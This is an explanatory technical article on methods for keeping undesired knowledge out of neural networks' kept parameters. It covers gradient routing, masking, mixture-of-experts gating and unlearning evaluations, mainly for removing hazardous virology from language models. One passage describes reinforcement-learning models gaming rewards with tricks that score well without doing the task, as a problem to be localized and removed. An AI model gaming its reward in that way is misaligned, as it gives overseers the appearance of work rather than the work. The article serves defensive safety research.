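# Hard and soft separation of undesired learning signals in neural network training

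## Undesired learning signals and the ways to separate them

Separating learning signals means controlling which parts of a neural network learn from which parts of the training data. Developers do this when the data teach something that they do not want the finished model to have. For example, a company may train a language model for public release on a very large body of text, a small part of which is hazardous biology, such as research papers on dangerous viruses. The company would like the model to learn everything except that part. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model on roughly 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of virology and 16 billion of general text, so virology made up about a quarter of one per cent of the data.

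In 2025 OpenAI released an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone may download. According to its documentation, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Training such a model to refuse dangerous questions is a weak defence, since the knowledge stays in the parameters and whoever downloads them can train the refusals away. In a statement on open-weights models, Anthropic said biology was a particular worry because a capable model might help someone turn viruses into weapons quickly, while a defence takes years to build. Anthropic disputed a letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and preferred to decide the matter by testing models before release.

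Undesired learning signals include more than hazardous knowledge. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, it can also be rewarded for a trick that scores well without doing the task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) treats attempts flagged for such tricks much as other work treats virology papers. In other cases, the undesired signal comes from a second task that conflicts with the first, or from a protected attribute, such as job applicants' sex, that a hiring model picks up from past decisions.

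### How a network learns from an example

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model predicts the next token from a stretch of text, and a formula then scores the prediction's error as a single number, the loss. The calculation from input to loss is called the forward pass. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program computes the gradient by working back through the calculation from the loss, multiplying together the local rates of change at each step. This procedure is called backpropagation, and the pass back through the calculation is the backward pass. An update then moves every parameter a small step against its gradient: new w = old w − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets the step size.

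Dive into Deep Learning's *Automatic Differentiation* works this through for a model with two parameters, the intercept and slope of a straight line. The data are three points, with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and targets 1, 1 and 0. The intercept starts at 1 and the slope at 0, so the line predicts 1 everywhere. It matches the first two targets and misses the last by 1, so the loss, the sum of the squared errors, is 1. The gradient is (2, 4). With η = 0.1, one update moves the parameters from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4) and lowers the loss to 0.4.

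A developer can also change the backward pass without changing the forward pass. The basic tool is the stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged but sends no gradient back through it. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, `x ** 2` has the value 9 and the gradient 6 at x = 3, while `stop_gradient(x) ** 2` has the same value but a gradient of 0. The operation blocks the gradient only along the path where it is placed, so gradient still flows through any other path. If u = x² and z = u·x, the gradient of z at x = 3 is 27, and a stop-gradient on u reduces it to 9, because x still enters z directly.

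A small extension turns this switch into a dial. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace a value a inside the network by

m × a + (1 − m) × stop_gradient(a).

The two terms add up to *a* for any value of *m*, so the forward pass does not change. Only the first term sends a gradient back, so *m*, the mask weight, multiplies the gradient. A weight of 1 passes the gradient, 0 blocks it, 0.25 lets a quarter through, and a negative value reverses it.

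### Hard and soft separation

The undesired signal is the part of the training gradient that teaches something the developer does not want the final model to have. Forget data are the examples that carry this signal, and retain data are the examples the model should learn from. The undesired signal is only part of the gradient from the forget data, since a model trained on a virology paper also learns grammar and ordinary cell biology. Kept parameters are the weights that remain in the final model. Removable parameters are weights the developer sets aside to take up the undesired signal and then ablates (deletes or switches off) after training.

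The straight line can serve as a toy example. Let the third point be the forget data, the intercept the kept parameter and the slope the removable one. At the start the line has no error on the other two points, so the whole gradient (2, 4) comes from the forget point. An ordinary update takes the parameters to (0.8, −0.4). Ablation then sets the slope to zero, but the intercept stays at 0.8, shifted by data that should not have affected it. Undesired signal that ends up in the kept parameters is called leakage.

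Hard separation lets a given signal reach a given parameter either fully or not at all. In the toy example, a mask weight of 0 on the intercept sends the update to (1, −0.4). Ablating the slope then restores (1, 0), which fits both retain points exactly and has the same error on the forget point as before the update. This clean result holds for only one step. With the slope at −0.4, the line misses the second point, which is retain data, so the next update starts to push the intercept up to compensate. The intercept, which will be kept, is then adapting to a slope that will later be removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by setting the removable parameters to zero during the forward pass on labelled retain data, so that the kept parameters learn to work without them.

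Soft separation weakens a signal by degree, and here the word "soft" hides a real ambiguity, because researchers apply it to three different mechanisms.

One way is to multiply the gradient by a fractional weight. With a mask weight of 0.25, the intercept moves to 0.95 instead of the 0.8 that an ordinary update would give.

Another soft method is to allow each update with some probability. When Roland and colleagues train on a batch of virology examples (a group that shares one update), the virology module always learns, but the shared parameters learn only with a probability that the developer chooses. Each update to the shared parameters is therefore applied in full or not at all, and the separation is soft only when averaged over many updates. With a probability of 0.25, the intercept moves to 0.8 one time in four and otherwise stays at 1, so it averages 0.95, the same value as when the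 update is multiplied by 0.25. The two methods agree in this way under the plain update rule above, but common optimizers rescale gradients before applying them, and then a fraction and a probability can have quite different effects.

The remaining mechanism is a penalty added to the loss. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) call such a term a "soft constraint"; theirs discourages a network from sending most of its work to a few modules, and they set its strength by hand. A penalty leaves the undesired gradient at full strength and adds an opposing one. Suppose the developer adds λ × (intercept − 1)² to the loss of the toy line. This term has no slope at the starting point, so the first update still moves the intercept to 0.8, and the penalty pulls it back only afterwards. A larger λ pulls harder, but with η = 0.1, any λ above 10 makes each correction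 overshoot by more than the error it corrects, and the intercept swings ever more widely. Fractions and probabilities can be lowered to zero without this instability, and at zero they become hard separation.

### Four places to intervene

Methods of separation fall into four families, according to the place in training where they act.

Gradient routing applies data-dependent masks to gradients during the backward pass, so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network. In its basic form, it leaves the forward pass unchanged. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a virology example in which the model can use its general knowledge to predict the next word of a virology text, but only the virology module learns from that text. The developer can delete the module after training. Cloud and colleagues mostly use binary masks, though their definition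 allows any real number.

Conditional computation acts on the forward pass by running only part of the network for each example. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, used small gating units to switch off large parts of a network and save computing time. In the version of Shazeer and colleagues, the output is a weighted sum over modules called experts, y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x), where the gate Gᵢ(x), a number the network computes from the input x, sets how much expert Eᵢ contributes. The gradient that reaches an expert's weights is multiplied by its gate, so an expert whose gate is 0 learns nothing from the example. A softmax gate turns scores into positive shares that add up to one, which leaves every expert some share of the learning. A top-k gate keeps the k highest scores and sets the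 other gates to exactly 0. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, shows that a softmax gate approaches a hard choice of one expert as its "temperature", a number that divides the scores, falls towards zero. The remaining difference comes from inputs on which the two best experts score almost equally.

Gradient surgery acts on the direction of the summed update. It comes from multi-task learning, where the developer wants the network to learn every task and keeps all the parameters, so the undesired part of one task's gradient is the part that works against another task. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. If one task's gradient g conflicts with another's gradient h, they replace g with g − (g·h / ‖h‖²)h, which removes the part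 of g that opposes h. For example, if g = (1, 1) and h = (−2, 0), the result is (0, 1). The method leaves gradients that do not conflict unchanged.

Adversarial feature removal acts on the representation, the intermediate values that a network computes from an input and bases its answer on. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) attaches a second classifier to the representation and trains it to tell which of two data sources an input came from. A layer between the representation and this classifier leaves values unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. As the classifier gets better at identifying the source, the layers below it change to make the source harder to identify. In effect, the developer imposes a penalty through a negative mask weight. The same method can target a protected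 attribute if the second classifier predicts that attribute instead of the data source.

| Family | Where it acts | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Backward pass | Mask weight 0 on the kept parameters for forget data | Fractional mask weight, or updates with a set probability |
| Conditional computation | Forward pass | Gate of exactly 0 for all but the chosen experts | Softmax gate, with a share for every expert |
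| Gradient surgery | Direction of the summed update | Subtract the whole conflicting component | Shrink that component |
| Adversarial feature removal | Representation | Erase a chosen direction from the representation | Penalty through a reversed gradient |

Gradient surgery doesn't fit neatly into the two columns. Even its hard version removes or keeps the whole gradient only along a given direction, so a single parameter may still receive part of the signal. The families can also be combined. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) masks gradients in a mixture-of-experts network so that, among the experts, only a designated group learns from hazardous text. On general text, it also excludes that group from the forward pass by setting the group's scores to minus infinity before the network chooses which experts to use.

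### Why discarding the data is not enough

Every method in the table can be judged by how much undesired signal still reaches the kept parameters and whether training stays stable. Deleting the forget data before training seems to avoid both leakage and instability. This filtering is the most extreme form of hard separation, with a mask weight of 0 for every parameter, and it adds nothing to the training process that could make it unstable.

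But filtering depends on accurate labels. Because such data sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, the pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) first checks documents against a blocklist and then has a trained classifier review only those the blocklist flags. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from that work has 98% recall at 44% precision, so it misses 2% of hazardous documents, and more than half of what it flags is harmless. Using it removes over 8% of the training data. Unwanted passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, where a label for the whole document cannot separate them. Every hazardous passage the filter misses trains the whole network at full strength. Gradient routing may do better here if absorption occurs, meaning that the removable parameters also take up forget data that nobody labelled.

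Even with better labels, useful and unwanted knowledge would still overlap. Cloud and colleagues argue that much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A filter aimed only at weapons may leave enough general biology for a model to infer the rest, and a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology. They expect routing to offer a better tradeoff between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping useful knowledge, though they concede that removing one ability may necessarily damage others closely tied to it. Anthropic goes further, acknowledging that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

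Filtering also yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an advantage of removable parameters: a single training run can produce two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it. The overlap between ordinary biology and hazardous knowledge remains a problem for the second model. Its kept parameters learn none of the ordinary biology in a virology paper under a hard rule, while under a soft rule they learn some of that biology along with some of the hazardous knowledge.

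## What counts as leakage and as stability

The amount of hazardous knowledge found in the kept parameters depends on how one looks for it. Researchers use "leakage" for at least four different findings, and a model can show one without showing another.

The narrowest kind of leakage is *update leakage*, in which a forget example directly changes a kept parameter. A developer can determine this from the training code by checking whether any gradient from a forget example reaches a weight that will stay in the model. *Output leakage* occurs when the model still performs well on forget data after the developer ablates the removable parameters. *Decoder leakage* occurs when a new decoder can recover the information that should be missing. The tester keeps the kept parameters fixed and trains the decoder on their activations (the intermediate values they produce for each input). *Relearning leakage*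 appears only under further training, when a short fine-tuning run on forget data restores the ability sooner than the same training would produce it in a model that never had it.

A model with no update leakage does not necessarily pass the other three tests. The clearest example is a small experiment with handwritten digits.

### A code split between digits

MNIST is a collection of small images of the digits 0 to 9. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Cloud and colleagues use a code of 32 numbers and try to make the top 16 describe only the digits 0–4 and the bottom 16 only the digits 5–9. When the network rebuilds a 3, a stop-gradient on the bottom half keeps the reconstruction error from changing how the network computes that half. If we want to keep the bottom half, the digits 0–4 are the forget data.

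A separate decoder, called a certificate, is trained to rebuild all ten digits from the bottom half's 16 numbers alone, to see what that half contains. Its training does not alter the code. The score is the average absolute error per pixel. With an ordinary autoencoder's code, the error is about 0.08. At 0.32, the certificate outputs nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

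| How the autoencoder trains | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties, one shared decoder | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, separate decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Digits 5–9 only, L1 penalty, no routing | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no penalty, no routing | 0.08 | 0.08 |
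| Digits 0–4 also train the bottom half, stronger L1 penalty there | 0.23 | 0.13 |

In the run with routing, no penalties and a separate decoder for each group of digits, each half of the code receives gradients from only five digits. Yet the certificate rebuilds the other five almost as well, with an error of 0.09 against 0.08. The encoder's earlier layers feed both halves and learn from all ten digits, but this sharing isn't necessary for the result. When an autoencoder trains only on the digits 5–9, without a penalty, the certificate still rebuilds both groups with an error of 0.08, even though no parameter of that encoder ever received a gradient from a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Masking gradients cannot keep out information that the network can learn to represent without the forget data. Presumably a code that can describe the strokes of a 6 or an 8 can also describe those of a 0 or a 3.

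The L1 penalty changes the result by adding 0.003 times the sum of the code's absolute values to the loss. Under this penalty, a number in the code stays away from zero only where it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. With routing, the bottom half gets no credit for reconstructing a 3, so the penalty pushes that half towards zero on a 3. Routing and the penalty together give the clean split, 0.32 against 0.08. A second penalty, which discourages correlations between the halves, matters less, and without it routing still gives 0.28 against 0.11. With both penalties but no routing, both errors are 0.13.

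Update leakage is neither necessary nor sufficient for decoder leakage. In the run with the least decoder leakage, the stop-gradient applies to the reconstruction error but not to the penalties, so the digits 0–4 still send a gradient into the bottom half, which teaches it to ignore them. Read literally, the term "update leakage" covers this gradient. The code can also split without it, since training on 5–9 alone with a weaker L1 penalty gives a split of 0.27 against 0.11. In the last row of the table, the digits 0–4 train the bottom half in full, but with a stronger penalty the certificate is still worse at rebuilding them (0.23) than in the routed run without penalties (0.09).

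The run with routing, no penalties and one shared decoder has an error of 0.32 on the forget digits, as good as the best result in the table. But its error on the digits it should keep is also 0.32, because the bottom half has lost the information about all the digits. Measuring only the forget digits would make this run look like a perfect separation.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to other tasks. Cloud and colleagues regard a split between digits as "unnatural", which is why it takes heavy regularization. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they found that routing produced most of the separation and the L1 penalty only sharpened it, though classification accuracy fell markedly.

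### Two scales for output leakage

With language models, the usual evidence of output leakage is the loss on forget data after ablation. Raw losses are hard to compare, because each further reduction costs more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert a loss into training time. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit a smooth curve, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps. Turned round, the curve gives s(ℓ), the step at which the ordinary model reached a loss of ℓ. The *compute ratio* is then

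compute ratio = s(final loss of the modified model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If the modified model's final loss on virology equals the ordinary model's loss at step 3,000, the compute ratio on virology is 0.3. The ideal ratio is 0 on forget data and at least 1 on everything else.

No one has brought the compute ratio on forget data close to 0. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues use two million generated children's stories sorted by topic, with a few topics as the forget data. Filtered models, which never saw those topics, still have a compute ratio of 0.78 on them, because a story about aliens shares most of its words and grammar with any other story. When Roland and colleagues allow no gradient from forget topics into the shared parameters of their modular model, the ratio after ablation is 0.69. Update leakage is then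 zero, but the outputs on forget data are still fairly good. Most of the 0.69 comes from ordinary competence in English, so the whole figure can't be called leakage. The lower ratio also doesn't show that the modular model beats filtering, because its compute ratio on the other topics is lower too, 0.90 against 0.96.

Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the zero point elsewhere. They ask how much forget data an ordinary model would need to see in order to do as well on forget data as the ablated one. In their experiment the retain data are English children's stories and the forget data are Spanish translations, some of which carry no label and so train the network without a mask. For comparison, they train ordinary models on all the English plus growing amounts of Spanish, which gives a curve from Spanish tokens to loss on Spanish. They then find the point on the curve that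 matches the ablated model, interpolating between the two nearest ordinary models. The *leakage ratio* is

leakage ratio = forget tokens an ordinary model needs for the same forget loss / unlabelled forget tokens in the routed run.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model was trained on 144 million unlabelled forget tokens. After ablation, its loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 forget tokens. The leakage ratio is 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Under filtering, the ratio is 1 by definition, because the model trains as usual on any Spanish the filter misses.

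In the model with 64 million parameters, the ratio stays between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish is unlabelled. The experiments covered models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and the larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled Spanish. This trend is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text, and the removable part made up a smaller share of their network because it stayed at one attention head and 64 hidden units per layer. All four models are also tiny by current standards.

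The leakage ratio measures only output leakage. In the same experiment, the labelled Spanish text also updates the embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers), which stay in the final model. The experiment therefore has update leakage by design, yet the ratio is below one per cent. The ratio also depends only on the forget loss, so leakage looks smaller if the ablation damages the model as a whole.

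### When the outputs look clean

Low output leakage does not rule out decoder leakage. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests seven unlearning methods, which edit a model after ordinary training to remove something it learned. Here, the models classify photographs into ten classes, and the methods try to remove one class. Several methods reduce accuracy on that class to zero, yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, still identifies the class reliably. The probe's accuracy on the forgotten class is 98.2% in the original model and 45.1% in a model retrained without that class, still far above the 10% expected from random guessing. As with the digits, a network can represent things it was never trained to label. The retrained model's score is therefore the sensible target for a probe, and a method that reduces the probe's accuracy to chance has probably destroyed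 something else. Two methods come close to the retrained model, at 49.4% and 54.2%, but the probe's accuracy on the other nine classes falls to 85.2% and 23.9%, respectively.

A model's weights can also retain an ability when its outputs match almost exactly those of a model that never had it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a model that has learned everything to reproduce the outputs of an "oracle" that never saw the forget data, until the two agree almost exactly on both forget and retain data. It also trains a randomly initialized model to match the oracle in the same way. All three models then train on forget data for 500 steps. The model that once had the ability regains it quickly, while the other two learn it much more slowly, in both language and arithmetic. Since the three models' outputs were nearly the same at the start, the difference must come from the weights.

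There is less evidence for the step from decoder leakage to relearning leakage. A decoder reads activations that the current weights produce, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can reconnect knowledge that no longer shows in any activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports results that suggest this happens with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the data to be forgotten. Reading the RMU model's intermediate layers through its own output layer recovers nothing, but editing the weights restores much of the lost accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, because a freshly trained decoder might have found more than the output layer did, and editing weights is not quite the same as fine-tuning them.

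These examples come from models in which all the weights were first trained on the forget data. They show that the tests can give different results, but not that a model trained with separation from the start would fail them. They also explain why work on separation now usually includes a relearning test. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on information learned in pretraining, for every unlearning method it examined that had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

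But a relearning result is hard to interpret without its settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varies them one at a time. Fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retain data recovers the most, and a model can look robust when the attacker has only retain data, then recover most of the forgotten content once forget data are added. The optimizer matters just as much. In one comparison, plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model and Adafactor ruined all of them, so neither run tested robustness. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited model no longer outputs a memorized secret, but a probe still reads it without error. One training step on the secret brings it back, but fifty steps on background text from the same domain do not.

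Any model will learn the forget data if it trains on them for long enough, even if it never saw them before, so the comparison has to be with a filtered model. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on 128 passages from each forget topic. The compute ratio on those topics rises from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtered models and from 0.77 to 0.86 for their modular model in its usual configuration. The modular model therefore gains no more than the filtered ones, which is the best result one can ask of separation. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on forget data, the ratio rises from 0.84 to 0.98, because the method mostly hid what the model knew.

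### Removal or general damage

A model that has learned very little about any topic can still pass tests of forgetting. In the same experiment, DEMix, a design that gives each topic its own expert and has no large shared module, has the lowest compute ratio on forget topics, 0.26. Fine-tuning raises it only to 0.30. But DEMix's ratio on the ordinary topics is 0.25, so it has learned very little about those either.

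Ablation itself can damage a model's general performance. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small part of a 0.7-billion-parameter language model and then deleted that part. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the first increase alone is not evidence of selective removal. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text. This difference is the evidence for separation. In a smaller experiment, they trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons had a negligible effect, so the forgetting came from the routing.

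Damage can also inflate the loss in a more superficial way, by skewing how much probability the model gives each word overall. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of about 10.8. An ablated model that gives common Spanish words a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 on them, which is worse than uniform guessing but easy to reduce. Shilov and colleagues correct for this before they compare forget losses, in a step they call logit calibration. They add one trainable number per token to the model's scores and fit these numbers on both forget and retain data, with 100 times as much weight on the retain loss. Each number is the same in every context, so it can correct how often the model predicts a word overall but can't help it predict where the word occurs.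 They calibrate filtered models the same way. However, they calculate the leakage ratios from uncalibrated losses to simplify the comparison across model sizes. Some of the apparent leakage trend could therefore reflect how badly ablation skews the word probabilities at each size.

A weak model may relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly, so relearning tests need their own control. In a later experiment on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues' routed model ended with a slightly higher retain loss than the filtered models. They therefore fine-tuned the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, where their loss on general knowledge matched the routed model's. The routed model still took about as long to relearn biology as the more lightly filtered model, but its loss fell faster at first, which they read as a sign that part of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

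*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) notes that when a model recovers little accuracy under attack, the removal may be robust, but the method may also have removed nothing or the model may have collapsed. The paper distinguishes these cases by measuring how much unlearning changed the model's internal structure, both for the forgotten topic and for the knowledge around it. RMU and a variant of it mainly changed the structure for the forgotten topic, and their models regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy under a modest attack.

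### Three senses of stability

Stability, like leakage, is a loose term. Most familiarly, it means that training converges, meaning that the loss settles and the result is usable. The comparison again has to be with ordinary training, which may be unstable by itself, so a collapse under a separation method counts against the method only if ordinary training is stable under the same settings. In the main experiment of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, two of three runs with no intervention collapsed, and the final models solved far fewer problems than the model they had started from.

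Stability can also mean that the separation persists as training goes on, which convergence does not guarantee. In the toy line from the introduction, a mask weight of 0 protected the intercept for one update, after which the intercept began to compensate for the falling slope. If training continues under the same mask, it converges smoothly to an intercept of 9/7, about 1.29, and a slope of −4/7. After ablation the line predicts 1.29 where it should predict 1. Ordinary training with no mask would have ended with an intercept of 7/6, about 1.17, so the hard mask left the kept parameter further from 1 even though it blocked every direct update. The remedy of Shilov and colleagues, which sets the slope to zero on retain points, keeps the intercept at 1 throughout.

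In real networks, separation has to be measured during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tracks how often the model exploits its reward as training proceeds, with and without the removable parameters, and finds that by the end the exploits depend entirely on those parameters. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later stages of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken their separation.

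The remaining sense of stability is tolerance, which means that the result survives a different random seed and modest changes of settings. A result can survive a change of seed but not a change of settings. In the digit experiment with routing and both penalties, the middle 90% of runs lay between 0.31 and 0.33 on the forget digits and between 0.08 and 0.09 on the others, so the seed hardly mattered, but dropping the penalties ruined the split. Cloud and colleagues report that some difference between the two groups of digits appears under a wide range of settings, but that a striking difference needs particular ones. They list the choice of data to route, the region to route it to and the mask weights as sensitive.

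A setting can also be harmless over most of its range and harmful at one extreme. Roland and colleagues sometimes switch on a random removable module while the model trains on general text, so that the shared parameters learn to work both with and without one. When a module is on 40% to 80% of the time, the compute ratio on general text is about 0.93 whether or not a module is active. When one is always on, the shared parameters never train alone, and the ratio drops to 0.79 after ablation.

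## Stop-gradient partitions and the parameters they fail to cover

The digit autoencoder needed only one stop-gradient because the test measured only what one code contained. A language model's knowledge is spread across many weight matrices, and a stop-gradient protects only those whose gradient has to pass through it. So a mask can completely block updates to some of the kept parameters while still letting every forget example update others.

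### Masks on the connections of a network

Cloud and colleagues define gradient routing on the computational graph, a diagram of the network's calculation. Each value in the calculation, including each parameter, is a node, and an edge runs from a value to every later value that depends on it directly. For each training example, the developer gives every edge a mask weight α. Let D(v) be the routed derivative, which takes the place of the ordinary gradient of the loss L with respect to node v. It starts at the loss with D(L) = 1 and works backwards:

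D(v) = Σᵤ α(v→u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over the nodes u that v feeds directly, and ∂u/∂v is the local derivative. If every α is 1, the formula is plain backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along one path from the loss back to v without affecting the other paths.

Their sample program, written in the machine-learning library PyTorch, takes one mask per layer and uses the mask-weight formula from the introduction to blend each layer's output with a detached copy of itself. "Detach" is PyTorch's name for the stop-gradient.

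This program masks activations, as do all of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, and it does so only in a few chosen layers. Masking adds one multiplication per masked activation, which is negligible compared with the network's other matrix multiplications. But it covers fewer weights than one might expect.

### What each hard mask blocks

Take a block of two layers, y = W₂h with h = f(W₁x). The matrix W₁ turns the input x into a set of hidden units, f is a simple function applied to each unit, and W₂ combines the units into the output y. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, backpropagation gives

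gradient of W₂ = δhᵀ

gradient of h = W₂ᵀδ

gradient of W₁ = (W₂ᵀδ ⊙ f′(W₁x))xᵀ

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, f′ is the slope of f, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

Suppose the developer masks the gradient of h, W₂ᵀδ, with a 0 for every kept hidden unit. This gradient is a factor in the third line, so the W₁ weights that feed the kept units receive no gradient. The gradient of W₂, in the first line, depends only on δ, which backpropagation computes before it reaches the mask, and h, which comes from the forward pass. In the graph, W₂ and h have separate edges into y, and only the edge from h is masked. A forget example therefore still trains the W₂ weights that carry the kept units' output onwards.

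Masking parameter gradients covers the parameters that stop-gradients miss. The program computes all three lines as usual, then sets the gradient entries for kept weights to zero in both W₁ and W₂. The formula for D(v) also applies here, with the masks on the edges that leave the parameters. Cloud and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to choosing a separate learning rate for each parameter and each example.

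Another way is to set the kept units themselves to zero in the forward pass. No gradient then reaches the weights into or out of those units, but this changes y, and therefore the loss, δ and every other gradient.

A small block with one input, one output, one kept hidden unit and one removable one shows the differences. Here f leaves positive numbers unchanged, the input is 1, and both weights in W₁ are 1. The weights in W₂ are 2 for the kept unit and 1 for the removable one, so the output is 2 + 1 = 3. A forget example has the target 5, and the loss is half the squared error, so the loss is 2 and δ = −2. The table gives the loss and the gradients under each method.

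| Method | Loss | Kept weight in W₁ | Kept weight in W₂ | Removable weight in W₁ | Removable weight in W₂ | Input x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Mask on the kept unit's activation gradient | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Mask on parameter gradients | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Kept unit set to zero in the forward pass | 8 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

After one update with a learning rate of 0.1, we delete the removable unit. Before the update, the kept unit alone gave an output of 2. After an ordinary update it gives 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08, which is much closer to the forget target. With the activation mask it gives 1 × 2.2 = 2.2, and with either of the other two methods it stays at 2. So the activation mask stops most, but not all, of the output leakage in this example.

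The last column matters in a deep network because earlier layers learn from the gradient with respect to x. The activation mask reduces this gradient from −6 to −2 by blocking the part that flows through the kept unit. Removable weights in earlier layers are then updated as if the kept unit had no influence on the answer. Parameter masks leave the gradient unchanged. Setting the kept unit to zero distorts it differently, because the removable unit then has to produce the whole answer by itself.

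Parameter masks are hard to apply to single examples, because training programs normally sum the gradients of a whole batch, after which they can't mask one example's contribution. The forget examples therefore need their own batch or backward pass. An activation mask can differ from one token to the next, which let Cloud and colleagues route 20 individual virology words.

### Selective Gradient Masking

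In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced Selective Gradient Masking, which masks parameter gradients throughout a language model. Their models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer has several heads, which collect information from earlier tokens. The MLP is the two-layer network described above. Both end in a projection that writes the result back to the model's main vector. The projection matrix is W₂ in the MLP and a similar matrix, W_O, in the attention layer.

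In every block, the developer reserves a few heads and a few hidden units for the forget data. The removable parameters are the weights that feed these heads and units, and the parts of W_O and W₂ that carry their output onward. Nearly all other parameters are kept, including the biases added after each projection and, by default, the embeddings. The partition does not cover the small number of parameters in the normalization layers, which rescale values between the other layers and learn from all the data.

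The treatment of an example depends on its label.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Normal | Gradients of kept parameters set to 0 | Removable |
| Labelled retain data | Removable parameters set to 0 | Normal | Kept |
| Unlabelled data | Normal | Normal | Both |

After training, the developer ablates the removable parameters. The unlabelled group, meant for text that the classifier is unsure about, has no separation rule, so a biology passage in an unlabelled article can train every weight in the model. The low leakage ratios in the Spanish experiment suggest that little of what the model learns this way stays in the kept parameters, but the masks alone do not guarantee this.

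### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label. Biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget data. A random tenth of the remaining articles were labelled retain data, and the rest were unlabelled. The removable part of each block was one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.

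The comparison was with two filtered models trained for the same number of steps. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the fields most likely to contain biology.

Shilov and colleagues report the results as *compute penalties*. Like the compute ratio, a compute penalty is based on how much computation an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. To estimate this, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve ℓ = αC^(−β) for each kind of text, where ℓ is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and α and β are fitted constants. The penalty is the share of the full computation that an ordinary model could do without and still match the tested model's loss. A penalty of 99% on biology therefore means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss on biology text with 1%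 of the computation.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent fields | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

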